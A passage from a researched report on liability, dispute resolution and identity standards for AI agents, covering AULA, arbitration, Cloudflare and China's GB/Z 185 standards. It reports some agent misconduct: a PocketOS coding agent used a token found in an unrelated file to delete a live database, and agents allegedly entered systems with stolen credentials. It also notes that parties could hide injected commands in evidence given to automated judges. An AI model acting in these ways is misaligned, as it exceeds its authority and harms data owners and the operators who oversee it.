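The outcome of an earlier case, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), depended on that kind of knowledge. B2C2's trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known up to the time of the trades. He had not known that the other traders were mistaken, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. His test suits AI agents better,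 because a programmer's state of mind reveals little about a purchase that the agent chose for itself months later.

### Is there a legal attribution gap?

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a long paper from November 2026, argues that current law and technology leave a "legal attribution gap". For every act of an agent, someone should be able to answer six questions:

- Which legal person does the agent act for?
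- Did that person have the authority to do this, and did they pass it on?
- Did they have the legal capacity, which a child, for example, may lack?
- What rights and obligations follow?
- Can anyone enforce them?
- Who is liable for any loss, and for how much?

The paper gives the example of a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent. Their access tokens show that each may connect to the other's systems. But the credit agreement and the limits on each agent's authority are in documents that neither agent can read, so nothing checks a payment against those terms as it is made.

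The proposed remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A public registry would tie each agent to a legal person. Contracts and mandates would be written in a form that software can apply, and a program called a legal interlock would check each action against them before the agent takes it. The interlock could allow the action, refuse it, send it elsewhere for a decision or escalate it to a person. Each decision would leave a record for use in a later dispute.

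Many lawyers see less need for new mechanisms. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard US restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys, not as the legal agent of either (see Mik's approving review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*, 2026). On this view, the software's independence doesn't change who is responsible for it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, reached the compatible conclusion that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can deal with most AI harm in England and Wales without a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

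The two sides disagree less than it seems. *Law at the Speed of AI* largely accepts the Taskforce's conclusion and objects mainly that courts are too slow and lack the necessary evidence. The Taskforce left open how to treat agents that carry out many steps on their own, and harm that several companies' systems contribute to. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that liability is harder to settle where there is no contract.

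In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the user or the business that deployed it, and that the company could face claims even if a customer had configured or supervised the agent.

The hotel case supports the lawyers on doctrine and the AULA proposal on evidence. Under contract law, both the user and the hotel can identify someone to sue. A judge would mostly need the messages between the two agents, which ordinary signed logs could provide without software that interprets statutes. The law leaves a wider gap for bystanders. The legal scholar Noam Kolt warns that if liability depends on how much control an operator has over its agent, an operator could reduce its liability by failing to control the agent. A negligence claim partly avoids this problem because that failure can itself be the fault.

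AULA would not close the gap for bystanders either, because it leaves harm to people outside its contracts to general law. An operator could also stay outside the system by refusing to register. The paper presents its claims about preventing failures as design claims, and simulation results are still to come.

#### What courts have decided since

The leading appeal ruling on an agent's act, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned hacking law and did not settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks could go further on liability. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and caused or allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems, partly with stolen credentials. These theories are still untested because the state filed its complaint only on 16 November.

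US regulators seem unlikely to accept "the agent went rogue" as an excuse. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa also describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a software supplier to car rental businesses, that hit a login problem in April 2026, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume holding the live database. Calling the agent rogue would not explain who had left such a powerful token where the agent could use it.

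### Procedures for a $260 claim

The user in the hotel case would spend more on a lawyer than she could win, so she needs a cheap procedure. Several such procedures already handle large numbers of small disputes.

Complaining to the company itself is usually quickest, although the company is then judging its own conduct. Marketplaces such as eBay have more reason to be fair because they stand between buyer and seller. An ombudsman is independent of the company. For example, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank to pay, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

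The EU's Digital Services Act created certified outside bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe, to review online platforms' decisions about content and accounts. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but can ignore the outcome. Under the domain-name dispute policy, by contrast, the company that sold the name must carry out the decision unless the loser promptly goes to court. Everyone who registers a name under .com and many other endings accepts this policy in advance. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) handles many of these cases.

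Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker whose ruling is normally final. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need only written evidence. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change.

| Procedure | Cost to the claimant | Speed | Volume and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's complaint system | Free | Often days | About 60 million disputes a year in the early 2010s, some 90% settled without staff |
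| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Free | Usually months, after the firm has had up to eight weeks to reply | About 306,000 new complaints in 2024/25, with about a third upheld |
| Appeals Centre Europe | A small fee, refunded to winners | Normally within 90 days | Nearly 10,000 disputes in its first year. Over three-quarters of some 1,500 decisions went against the platform, many because it had not supplied the content |
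| Domain-name policy (WIPO) | From $1,500 | About two months | 6,168 cases in 2024, with complainants winning more than nine in ten decisions |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | C$125 in Moffatt's case | 15 months after the flights in Moffatt's case | Moffatt recovered most of the sum claimed |
| AI arbitrator | Depends on the case | Meant to be faster than a human alone | No outcomes appear to be public |

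The success rates can't show which procedure is fairest, because each procedure attracts different cases. For example, domain name owners often don't reply, and trademark owners rarely spend $1,500 on a doubtful complaint.

Whether the defendant has to take part matters more. The European Commission ran an online platform for disputes between consumers and traders, but traders could ignore complaints, and most did. Only about 200 cases a year across the EU reached a dispute body through it, and the Commission closed the platform in July 2025.

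#### The hotel case before an online tribunal

Suppose the user brings her claim against the first operator before a tribunal like the one in Moffatt's case. She submits the hotel's bill and a screenshot of her instruction. The operator replies that its agent passed the $200 limit to the booking agent, which ignored it.

She should win, because the operator sold her a booking service and she isn't responsible for its choice of subcontractor. If a suitable room would have cost her the full $200, the tribunal should award her $260 plus her fees. The hotel keeps its $460, since it supplied what someone ordered. The operator can then use the agents' messages to recover the $260 from the booking firm.

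The result could change if the operator's terms exclude liability for mistakes. The operator would first have to produce those terms, which Air Canada failed to do, and the tribunal would then have to decide whether consumer law allows the exclusion.

#### The hotel case under a domain-style policy

Suppose every operator must accept a dispute policy to obtain agent IDs. Under the equivalent policy for domain names, a trademark owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that its holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The panel can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award money.

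An equivalent panel for agents could suspend the booking firm's IDs if the firm had acted in bad faith. One wrong booking doesn't show bad faith, so the user would lose her case. If the firm had ignored two hundred similar complaints, the panel might infer bad faith and suspend the IDs, but the user still wouldn't recover the $260 she lost.

This procedure therefore works better for removing persistent offenders than for compensating the people they harm. Issuers could keep its most useful feature, that operators accept it in advance, and also require operators to agree to pay small awards. A hotel or a bystander could then bring a claim without having a contract with the operator.

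### Who holds the evidence

The user's own evidence may be a single screenshot, while the two operators she is complaining about hold the agents' instructions, tool calls and messages. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends action logs that let users see what an agent did, when and why. The logged reasons are less reliable than the rest of the log, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the action.

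A signature on a log identifies who signed it but doesn't prove that the log is complete. An operator could leave out the message containing the $200 limit. Under AULA, each side's system would submit a signed record of the decision it made, and software would compare the two, which would expose an operator that altered its own version. But according to the paper, a system could still forge or suppress records of acts that no counterparty checks, and two companies could agree on the same false account.

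Simpler measures would help with most small claims. Rules could require operators to keep relevant logs for a fixed period and give the user a copy on request. If a log were missing without a good reason, the tribunal could assume it would have supported the user, much as Rivers did over the missing fare. These measures would make deleting logs unprofitable, but they would also require operators to store more personal data.

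### Appealing against a block

Operators and users also need a remedy when someone wrongly stops an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, confirming what the customer authorised it to do, or deciding who is liable.

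An operator generally has no right to make a website admit its agent, and the ruling in Amazon's case did not create one. A blocked operator may have to rely on a contract, competition law or the site's goodwill.

EU users have somewhat more protection if an online platform closes their account over something they posted. They can complain to the platform and then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. But those rules cover decisions about users' content, so they may not apply to a filter that rejects an agent's requests without notice.

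A workable appeal would start with a notice giving the reason for the block and examples of the offending requests. The operator could answer with its logs and explain what it had fixed. Meanwhile, the site could let the agent search but not buy, which would limit the harm if either side were wrong. A person should review the case quickly, because a booking firm could lose its customers during a 90-day appeal. Users whose own agents worked properly should be able to appeal separately, since the operator may not bother to defend a small group.

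### Forced arbitration and automated judges

Many US companies' terms require customers to use arbitration and forbid them from suing as a group. A 2015 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of such clauses found that, across six kinds of financial product, consumers brought only about 25 arbitration claims a year for $1,000 or less. In the disputes from 2010 and 2011 that arbitrators decided, consumers won something on 32 of 158 claims, and companies did on 227 of 244. The comparison exaggerates any bias, because many of the companies' claims were for unpaid debts that nobody contested. The tiny number of small claims is more worrying, because it suggests that if an agent overcharged a million users by $20 each, hardly any would file.

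Arbitration clauses can become expensive for the companies that wrote them when many people file claims at once. In 2020 a US judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. AI could make such mass filings easier by drafting each person's claim. In the EU, rules on unfair contract terms make it much harder for companies to force consumers into arbitration.

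An automated judge could make even a $20 claim worth deciding, but it would bring new risks. A party could hide commands in its evidence, as attackers already do on web pages. Designers could guard against this by keeping the evidence separate from the judge's instructions and having a person check suspicious files. Two other risks are harder to notice from a single case. A large operator that appears in thousands of cases could learn which arguments tend to win, an advantage over a user who appears only once. The system could also repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Users would need a free appeal to a human, and outsiders would need published results broken down by operator to see whether one company kept winning.

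## Who builds and runs the infrastructure

If operators must accept a dispute policy before they get agent IDs, the issuer needs the power to enforce that condition. Someone also has to write the technical standard, keep the registry and punish those who break the rules. One organisation can do all four jobs, but for domain names several organisations share them.

| Job | Who does it for domain names | What it would mean for the booking agent |
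|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The IETF | Deciding what an agent ID contains and how to check it |
| Issuing | Registrars, the companies that sell names | Checking the booking firm and signing its credential |
| Running the registry | One operator for each ending, such as Verisign for .com | Keeping the list of valid and cancelled IDs |
| Enforcing | ICANN, which can expel a registrar, along with courts and dispute panels | Refusing, suspending or fining those who break the rules |

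ICANN, a California non-profit, worked under a US government contract until 2016. It is now funded mainly by fees from registries and registrars. Registrars pay roughly 20 cents a year for each domain name and pass the cost on to customers, so ICANN's income grows as more names are registered and doesn't depend on donations or an annual budget vote.

Agents have no equivalent body. Phone number registries were largely under central control, whereas engineers are developing agent protocols in many separate forums, according to slides from a March workshop held by the UN's telecoms agency, ITU (2026).

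### Companies that do several jobs at once

Cloudflare does parts of all four jobs. One of its engineers co-wrote Web Bot Auth, and the company keeps a list of verified bots and filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity from that list, saying Perplexity had disguised its crawlers to reach pages that site owners had closed to them. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it. Cloudflare may well have been right, but it both investigated the case and decided it, and Perplexity had no independent body to appeal to.

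Payment networks are in a similar position. Visa wrote its Trusted Agent Protocol, decides which agents to approve and publishes those agents' keys for shops to check. It can also enforce its rules, because shops and banks must accept them to handle Visa cards. EMVCo, which is drafting the shared record of users' intentions, belongs to six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard.

Cloud identity providers such as Microsoft and Okta mostly issue credentials and run directories for agents inside their customers' companies. The customer sets the rules and can switch providers, although moving thousands of agents would be a lot of work.

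Companies that run private systems can pay for upkeep with the transaction or subscription fees they already charge. They can also change a bad rule within days. But their paying customers are usually shops, banks or employers. A small operator that one of these companies wrongly rejects may lose access to thousands of websites or shops at once and have no contract under which to complain.

### Shared standards bodies

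Companies that don't want a rival to own a standard often develop it together in a non-profit body. These bodies differ in who may take part and who decides.

| Body | Who can take part | Who decides | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, free of charge by email | Working groups, by "rough consensus" instead of formal votes | The Internet Society, sponsors and meeting fees |
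| W3C, which develops web standards | Members, plus anyone in its community groups | Members review each standard before it becomes final | Mostly members' dues |
| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs an agreement on intellectual property | Members vote on final specifications | Mostly members' dues |
| FIDO Alliance | Members | Board members set the direction | Mostly members' dues |
| Decentralized Identity Foundation | Mainly members | Working groups, within the foundation's rules | Dues and sponsorship |
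| Agentic AI Foundation | Members, with some meetings open for anyone to watch | A board on which the largest payers have guaranteed seats | Members' dues |

The IETF is the most open of the six. *Agent Identity Registry System*, by Christopher Drake, proposes a federated registry for agents. No working group had adopted it when Drake revised it in October 2026. Another proposal, *Agent Identity Management* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), expired in May because nobody had renewed it. Anyone can submit a draft, but getting one adopted takes years of meetings and emails, and large companies can pay engineers to do that work.

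W3C's community groups are also open to all, but their reports are not W3C standards. 常, who co-chairs the group on agent protocols, proposes a federated network in *AWiki* (2026). Each domain can host its own agents' identities, and the design aims to support about ten billion agents and give users control of their own keys. AWiki is also the name of 常's own project, so the proposal partly promotes it.

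*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. One IETF group, for example, is working on how publishers can state whether AI companies may use their content, while the Web Bot Auth group is working on how websites can recognise the bots that visit them. The first group's work does not include enforcement, which standards bodies generally leave to others.

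#### What $350,000 buys

The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed in December 2025, hosts the Model Context Protocol. Google's Agent2Agent protocol was due to move there too, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation launched with fewer than 40 members. By August 2026 it had 247, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

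The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its prices. The figures below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more.

| Level | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board. All eight places are taken |
| Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing a representative to the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | A place in working groups, but no board seat of its own |
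| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

The eight Platinum members also fill the technical committee that reviews new projects, with one seat each, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the board. A start-up with 20 employees can join for $10,000, including its Linux Foundation membership, but it cannot buy a Platinum seat because none is left.

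The eight companies' seats matter most when the foundation decides which projects to accept and how to spend its money. The companies don't write every line of the protocols, since each project has its own maintainers. The technical committee records its meetings for anyone to watch, and one of the foundation's seven original working groups deals with identity and trust.

#### Capture by the largest participants

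A shared body is captured when a few participants steer it to serve their own interests. At the FIDO Alliance, people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the agent authentication group at its launch. People from Mastercard and Visa chaired the payments group, which started from designs by Google and Mastercard. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that the donation helps keep Google embedded in this market, however generous it looks.

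Starting with a working design saves time, and rivals on the same committee can check one another. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, worked together on an extension that lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a chat. It launched under the Agentic AI Foundation in January. But rivals may still agree on rules that suit all of them and burden everyone else. CVS Health, a pharmacy chain, gives shops some voice at FIDO, but a small hotel that wants to change the refund fields in a mandate would have to join, and only board members vote in board meetings. Before applying for the board, a company must pay for sponsor membership and take an active part in working groups for at least six months.

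The Decentralized Identity Foundation's framework for agent identity also began as a company's design. Vouched, which sells identity checks, donated it in March, and a task force from several organisations now develops it. Grace Rachmany, the foundation's director, argues that centralised identity systems break down when agents work across organisations (Decentralized Identity Foundation). The framework lets a hotel check the signature on a credential without arranging anything with the issuer beforehand, but the hotel still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. If it relies on someone else's list of trusted issuers, whoever keeps that list has much of the power that decentralisation was supposed to spread.

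### China's seven standards

China has gone further than any other large country towards a state-led system. On 26 June 2026 it announced seven standards on agent interconnection, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. An institute under the industry ministry led the drafting. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, a news report by 马, lists Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur among the drafters.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains what each part covers. The first sets out the overall architecture, and the other six would apply to the hotel case roughly as follows:

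1. A registration provider verifies the booking agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues a credential (parts 2 and 3).
2. The booking firm publishes a description of what the agent can do (part 4).
3. The user's agent looks for a booking agent through a discovery service and finds this one (part 5).
4. The two agents check each other's identity before they exchange any messages (parts 3 and 6).
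5. The booking agent calls the hotel's reservation tool (part 7).

If the booking agent misbehaves, the provider can suspend its account, restore it later or revoke it permanently. The ministry says each code belongs to a single agent, but not whether a firm running thousands of copies of one agent needs thousands of codes.

The standards are still voluntary. The "Z" in their number marks them as guidance, a status officials chose so that companies could still try different designs. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, reports that the government plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot projects. Standards for auditing agents and for trade between them are also on the way. In June China launched a system that requires a 29-digit code for every humanoid robot, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector*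 (2026). This suggests that the government is serious about requiring identity codes for agents too.

Speed is the clearest advantage of the Chinese approach. The institute and more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols in July 2025, and the finished guidance came out within a year. In November 2026, the IETF's working groups were still discussing what an agent's identifier should refer to. But the Chinese guidance is voluntary, which makes it easier to agree on than a protocol that rival companies will build into their products.

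Use has barely begun. 王 and 夏 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, reported for the state broadcaster in July that more than 2,000 agents had received codes at a ceremony for the first batch. This figure does not show how many businesses check the codes or whether a provider has ever suspended one. The Securities Times (2026) reported that more than 50 companies were running pilots.

State leadership has also produced several separate systems rather than one registry. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the same ministry, began a trial of its own network for registering and verifying agents. The Securities Times describes the network without mentioning the GB/Z 185 codes. The platform from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud is separate, and so is the system that splits a user's identity between two state agencies. These systems may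 eventually connect, but for now a Chinese operator has to choose among them, much as a Western one has to choose among protocols.

An official at the drafting institute says common formats will lower the technical barriers for small firms. This is untested but plausible, because a shared format would save a small developer from building a separate connection to each large platform. But if registration becomes mandatory, the developer will also face any fees and checks that come with it.

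### The United States prefers industry to lead

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* starts from the opposite assumption about who should lead. It promises to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols, and pay attention to research on agents' security and identity. NIST has also published design principles for identity systems (Booth), but it does not issue agent IDs or run a registry of them.

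Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part in NIST's work early, before it influences what the government buys and how supervisors treat banks. A bank might then adopt a voluntary standard because its examiner asks why it hasn't.

Some US officials want a more uniform identity system for the government's own agents. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August that controlling agents would work only "if we start with a common identity system". His office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn. The system would cover agents on government systems, where one employer can set the rules, so it is closer to a company directory than to a national register like the one China may build.

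### How the three arrangements compare

| | Private companies | Shared bodies | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, since one company can decide alone | Slow, because rivals have to agree | Fast at choosing a design, often slow to correct a bad one |
| Accountability | To customers and shareholders | Public drafts and records, but few ordinary users take part | To courts and voters, where these can restrain officials |
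| Small firms | Depend on a large company's approval | Can usually read the standards for free, but can rarely spare staff to shape them | May get cheap access, but can't opt out of a mandate |
| Capture | The owner openly serves its own interests | By members with the most money or engineers | By favoured companies or the government of the day |
| Surveillance | The company can profile agents across its customers' sites | Limited, since most of these bodies run no registry | The state can link agents to citizens |
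| Recognition abroad | Wherever the company does business | Good for technical formats | Stops at the border without an agreement |
| Upkeep | Customers' fees | Dues and donated staff time | Taxes or registration fees |

The shared bodies appear to pose the least surveillance risk partly because they leave the riskiest jobs to others. For example, a hotel may need to check a live list of revoked agents at any hour. Someone has to run the servers for that list, answer complaints and keep records, which a committee that meets every two weeks cannot do.

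### Should governments pay for it or require it?

The case for public money is strongest for upkeep. Everyone benefits from shared security software, but each company would prefer another to maintain it. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, the software encrypted connections for a large part of the web, but the project had one full-time developer and was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies pledged millions to support projects like it only after the flaw was found. Companies could neglect a revocation service for agents in the same way, because nobody notices it while it works.

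Public money can also run out. In April 2025, US officials extended the government's contract for running CVE, the worldwide catalogue of software flaws, within a day of its expiry. ICANN's small fee on each domain name looks safer than donations or a single government contract, though such a fee works only once many people are buying the product.

A legal mandate, unlike money, can make a large operator identify itself even when it would gain by hiding, and can stop a dominant platform from accepting only its own credentials. Governments also have powers that standards bodies lack, such as compelling an issuer to reveal who is behind an agent that has stolen someone's savings.

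But a mandate now might lock in a poor design. Engineers still disagree about what an ID should refer to, and a law that required the wrong kind could take years to amend. A mandate also doesn't guarantee careful checking, as the false grades on US phone calls show.

Aadhaar, India's public identity system, shows the appeal and dangers of a state service. The government has given more than a billion people a number that banks and welfare offices can check, and voluntary schemes rarely reach that scale. But some people lost food rations when the system failed to match their fingerprints. Uses of the number also spread until 2018, when India's Supreme Court struck down a provision that let private companies demand it. Uses of a state agent ID could spread in the same way, from making payments to reading the news.

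#### A duty from the state, a service from others

The legal-entity identifier (LEI) is a better model for companies that run agents. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found that they could not easily tell which companies owed money to which. They created a 20-character code for each company that trades in financial markets, and divided the work as follows:

- Regulators decide when a company must have a code. In the EU, for example, investment firms have not been allowed to trade for a client company without one since 2018.
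- The Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, accredits the issuers and publishes all the records for free.
- Several dozen competing issuers check companies' details and charge them a yearly fee, part of which pays for GLEIF.
- A committee of regulators from many countries oversees the foundation.

The LEI's main weakness is that many companies let their records lapse once they no longer need the code for a trade. An agent register would face the same problem. If a record had lapsed, the Harbour Inn's complaint could go to an office that closed last year.

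GLEIF also offers a signed, digital version of the code, which a booking firm could use to prove which company it is without the need for a new national database. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations working on ways to verify agents' authority.

A similar division could work for agents. The law might require anyone who runs agents that spend other people's money to have a verified legal identity, answer urgent complaints and keep logs. Operators could choose any accredited issuer of identity credentials, and standards bodies would set the formats. A regulator would check the issuers and remove the careless ones, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. The law would specify what operators must be able to do but not which protocol they must use, so they could adopt better technology as it develops.

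The design's one serious weakness is that operators pay the competing issuers that check them. It therefore needs a regulator with enough staff to test issuers and the will to expel a large one. Without that, private issuing with public duties could end up like the worst of the phone system. Registration would also intrude more on the privacy of individuals who run agents at home than on that of companies, so a register of every household's agents would need a much stronger justification.

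### When countries don't recognise each other's IDs

Suppose the booking firm is German and wants to book rooms in Shanghai after China has made its code mandatory. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that meets Chinese standards, which would directly affect foreign companies' access to the market. The firm would have to register its agent again, maintain two IDs for it and prove its identity in two formats. A large company can afford this, but a small one might stop selling rooms in China.

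The hotel also loses honest foreign guests if it refuses agents without a Chinese code. If it accepts these agents, it has to treat them like unsigned visitors, because it cannot tell a well-checked German ID from a worthless one. When a German issuer revokes an agent's ID for fraud, the Chinese registry may never receive notice, and the operator can carry on in China under its second code.

If the two countries publish their issuers' keys, a hotel's software can check a foreign signature in milliseconds. It is harder to establish whether the foreign issuer checked anyone's identity, and whether its government will help trace an agent after a theft or demand users' names in return. Those questions need an agreement between governments.

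The EU has such an agreement for people. Since 2018, public services in one member state have generally had to accept an approved electronic ID from another if it meets the level of assurance the service requires. Experts from other countries review each national system first. This works among countries that share privacy laws and a court, but the EU and China share neither.

China hopes that others will adopt its standards instead. An English translation is out, Russian and Arabic versions are planned, and the organisers plan to promote the standards in South-East Asia, according to 王 and 夏. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to propose its agent protocols to international bodies such as ISO and the ITU.

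A complete technical split is less likely than a legal one. Huawei, which helped write China's standards, is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Alibaba became one in August. Companies that sell in both markets have good reason to build software that translates between the two formats.

Legal recognition could start with companies, whose identities are mostly public. China already takes part in the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system, so a Chinese hotel and a German booking firm could look up each other's company records without either government revealing a citizen's name. The hotel would then have a company to complain to, but not a court order it could enforce in Germany. An agent that a private person runs from home would remain much harder to recognise abroad, because its ID helps a foreign victim only if some authority is willing to say whose it is.

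## Why companies and users would adopt it, or would not

A register of agents is of little use unless operators join it and websites check it. Whether they do depends on who pays for each kind of infrastructure and who gains from it.

Cloudflare argues that websites currently bear most of the harm from unidentified agents. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's November position paper, which covers disputed orders, abused passwords and articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advert. Cloudflare sells websites tools for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Harbour Inn's false reservations fit the argument well.

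| Infrastructure | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Operators manage the keys, and websites check the signatures | Websites can recognise agents they have dealt with before, and honest operators face fewer blocks |
| Agent IDs | Operators register their agents, and users may lose some privacy | Anyone who later needs to find out which copy caused the damage |
| Abuse desks | The operator employs staff to answer complaints | Mostly strangers, such as the Harbour Inn and its guests |
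| Rollbacks | Sellers lose some sales, and someone has to check each request | The user whose agent made a mistake, and others whom the mistake affected |

Much of the benefit of attribution and remedies goes to people who didn't choose to use the agent. Suppose an abuse desk would cost the booking firm $100,000 a year and prevent $300,000 in losses, of which only $30,000 would fall on the firm and its customers. The desk would prevent more in losses than it costs, but the firm would lose at least $70,000 a year by running it. Customers won't push for it either, since few people choose a booking service by how it treats hotels they don't stay at.

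Chan and colleagues say companies have a reason to offer oversight layers, because these make agents more useful. But they add that a company might not let users restrict activities it profits from, such as making purchases or viewing adverts.

### A model of signing

Signed requests are different from abuse desks because both sides can gain, but only if enough of the other side takes part. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. An operator signs its requests if

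*v* · *q* > *k*

where *q* is the share of websites that reward signing, for example by allowing more requests, *v* is the operator's gain if every website did so, and *k* is the cost of signing. If *v* = 10 and *k* = 3, the operator signs only when more than 30% of websites reward it.

Websites face a matching condition. A site rewards signing if

*w* · *p* > *c*

where *p* is the share of operators that sign, *w* is the site's gain if they all did, and *c* is the cost of checking signatures and offering the reward. If *w* = 10 and *c* = 4, the site needs more than 40% of operators to sign.

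Suppose 10% of operators and 10% of websites take part. An operator that signs gains 1 and pays 3, and a website gains 1 and pays 4, so both stop and signing dies out. If half of each group takes part, each participant gains 5, which is more than it pays, so others join until everyone takes part.

Both outcomes are stable because no one can do better by changing their choice alone. Operators would gain 7 and websites 6 if everyone took part, but both could remain at zero even if no one opposed the idea.

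Outside pressure can move the operator's threshold.

| Change | Operator's condition | Share of websites needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10*q* > 3 | More than 30% |
| A subsidy covers 2 of the cost | 10*q* > 1 | More than 10% |
| Hosting software signs by default, which cuts the cost to 0.5 | 10*q* > 0.5 | More than 5% |
| The law imposes a fine of 20, with a 10% chance of getting caught | 10*q* + 2 > 3 | More than 10% |
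| One website in five uses the signature to block the agent, which costs the operator 2 | 10*q* − 2 > 3 | More than 50% |

The last row resembles Perplexity's position, since identifying its shopping agent would have let Amazon block it.

Defaults set for websites could also encourage signing. Cloudflare filters traffic for a fifth of all websites. If it rewarded signing on all of them, *q* would reach 20%, which would justify signing if the cost fell below 2, but not at a cost of 3. Cloudflare has changed a default before. In July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner chose otherwise. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes this as a first for a major infrastructure provider.

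The model treats all operators as equal, but a few of them send most of the traffic. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests that one security firm observed in one month. If Meta signed everything Muse sends, it could therefore persuade more websites to check signatures than a thousand small operators could.

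### Uptake by late 2026

Several large companies have begun to sign automated requests. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, says OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, Google started signing for its bots and crawlers in June 2026, and Amazon has added signing to a browser it offers to agent developers. Shopify announced in May that signed requests could qualify for higher limits, which is the kind of reward the model assumes.

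Meta started more cautiously, signing some of its Muse agent's requests from around 12 October without announcing it. By the end of the month, few of Muse's requests carried a signature, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). There appears to be no public figure for the share of all agent requests that carry a valid signature.

Websites that use a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai can check signatures without building anything themselves. Akamai says in *The new reality of automated traffic* that it verifies each signature and lets the customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. This keeps the website's costs low, but *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) points out that a valid signature is not enough to decide whether to let the agent in.

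Protocols for connecting agents have spread faster than proof of identity. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports more than 110 million downloads a month for the Model Context Protocol and more than 150 organisations supporting Agent2Agent. Neither number measures use on ordinary websites. One developer's automated tests can download the same software many times, and an organisation can support a protocol without using it much.

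*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study of 177,436 tools, which found that software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads. The share of tools that change something outside the agent, instead of only reading information, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Mistakes by agents that use such tools can be harder to undo, which makes attribution more valuable.

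Few websites advertise a separate route for agents. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison) describes Cloudflare's scan of businesses, publishers and platforms among the 200,000 most visited domains. Of these sites, 78% had a robots.txt file, but fewer than 15 in total had either of two newer files that help agents find a site's tools. The scan would miss an MCP server on a site that published neither file, but an agent new to the site would also struggle to find it.

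Websites may be waiting to adopt agent infrastructure until more customers arrive through agents. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to the security company HUMAN (reported in Fortune, 2026). But it started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that it was still a tiny percentage of the total in 2025. More than 95% of all AI-driven traffic went to retail, media and travel sites, so they have the most reason to adopt the infrastructure first.

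### Agents that have no ID

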